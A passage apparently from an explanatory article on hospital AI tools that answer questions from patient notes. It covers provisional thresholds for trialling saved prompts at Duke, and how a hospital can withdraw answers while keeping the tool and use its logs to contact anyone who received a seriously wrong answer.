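| A sudden jump or drop in abstentions | Check the data supply, search and model before trusting further output |

No study has tested these limits, and published thresholds are also provisional. At Duke, a saved prompt can go to a small trial group once it has been tested on at least five patients and succeeded on more than 85% of them. With exactly five patients, it must succeed on all five, and its true success rate could still be as low as 57%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

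A hospital can withdraw the answers and keep the tool. The system could still list the notes that mention warfarin, with their dates, for the clinician to read. The hospital should also use its logs to contact anyone who received a seriously wrong answer, since withdrawing the answers won't correct a dose that someone has already copied into a chart.
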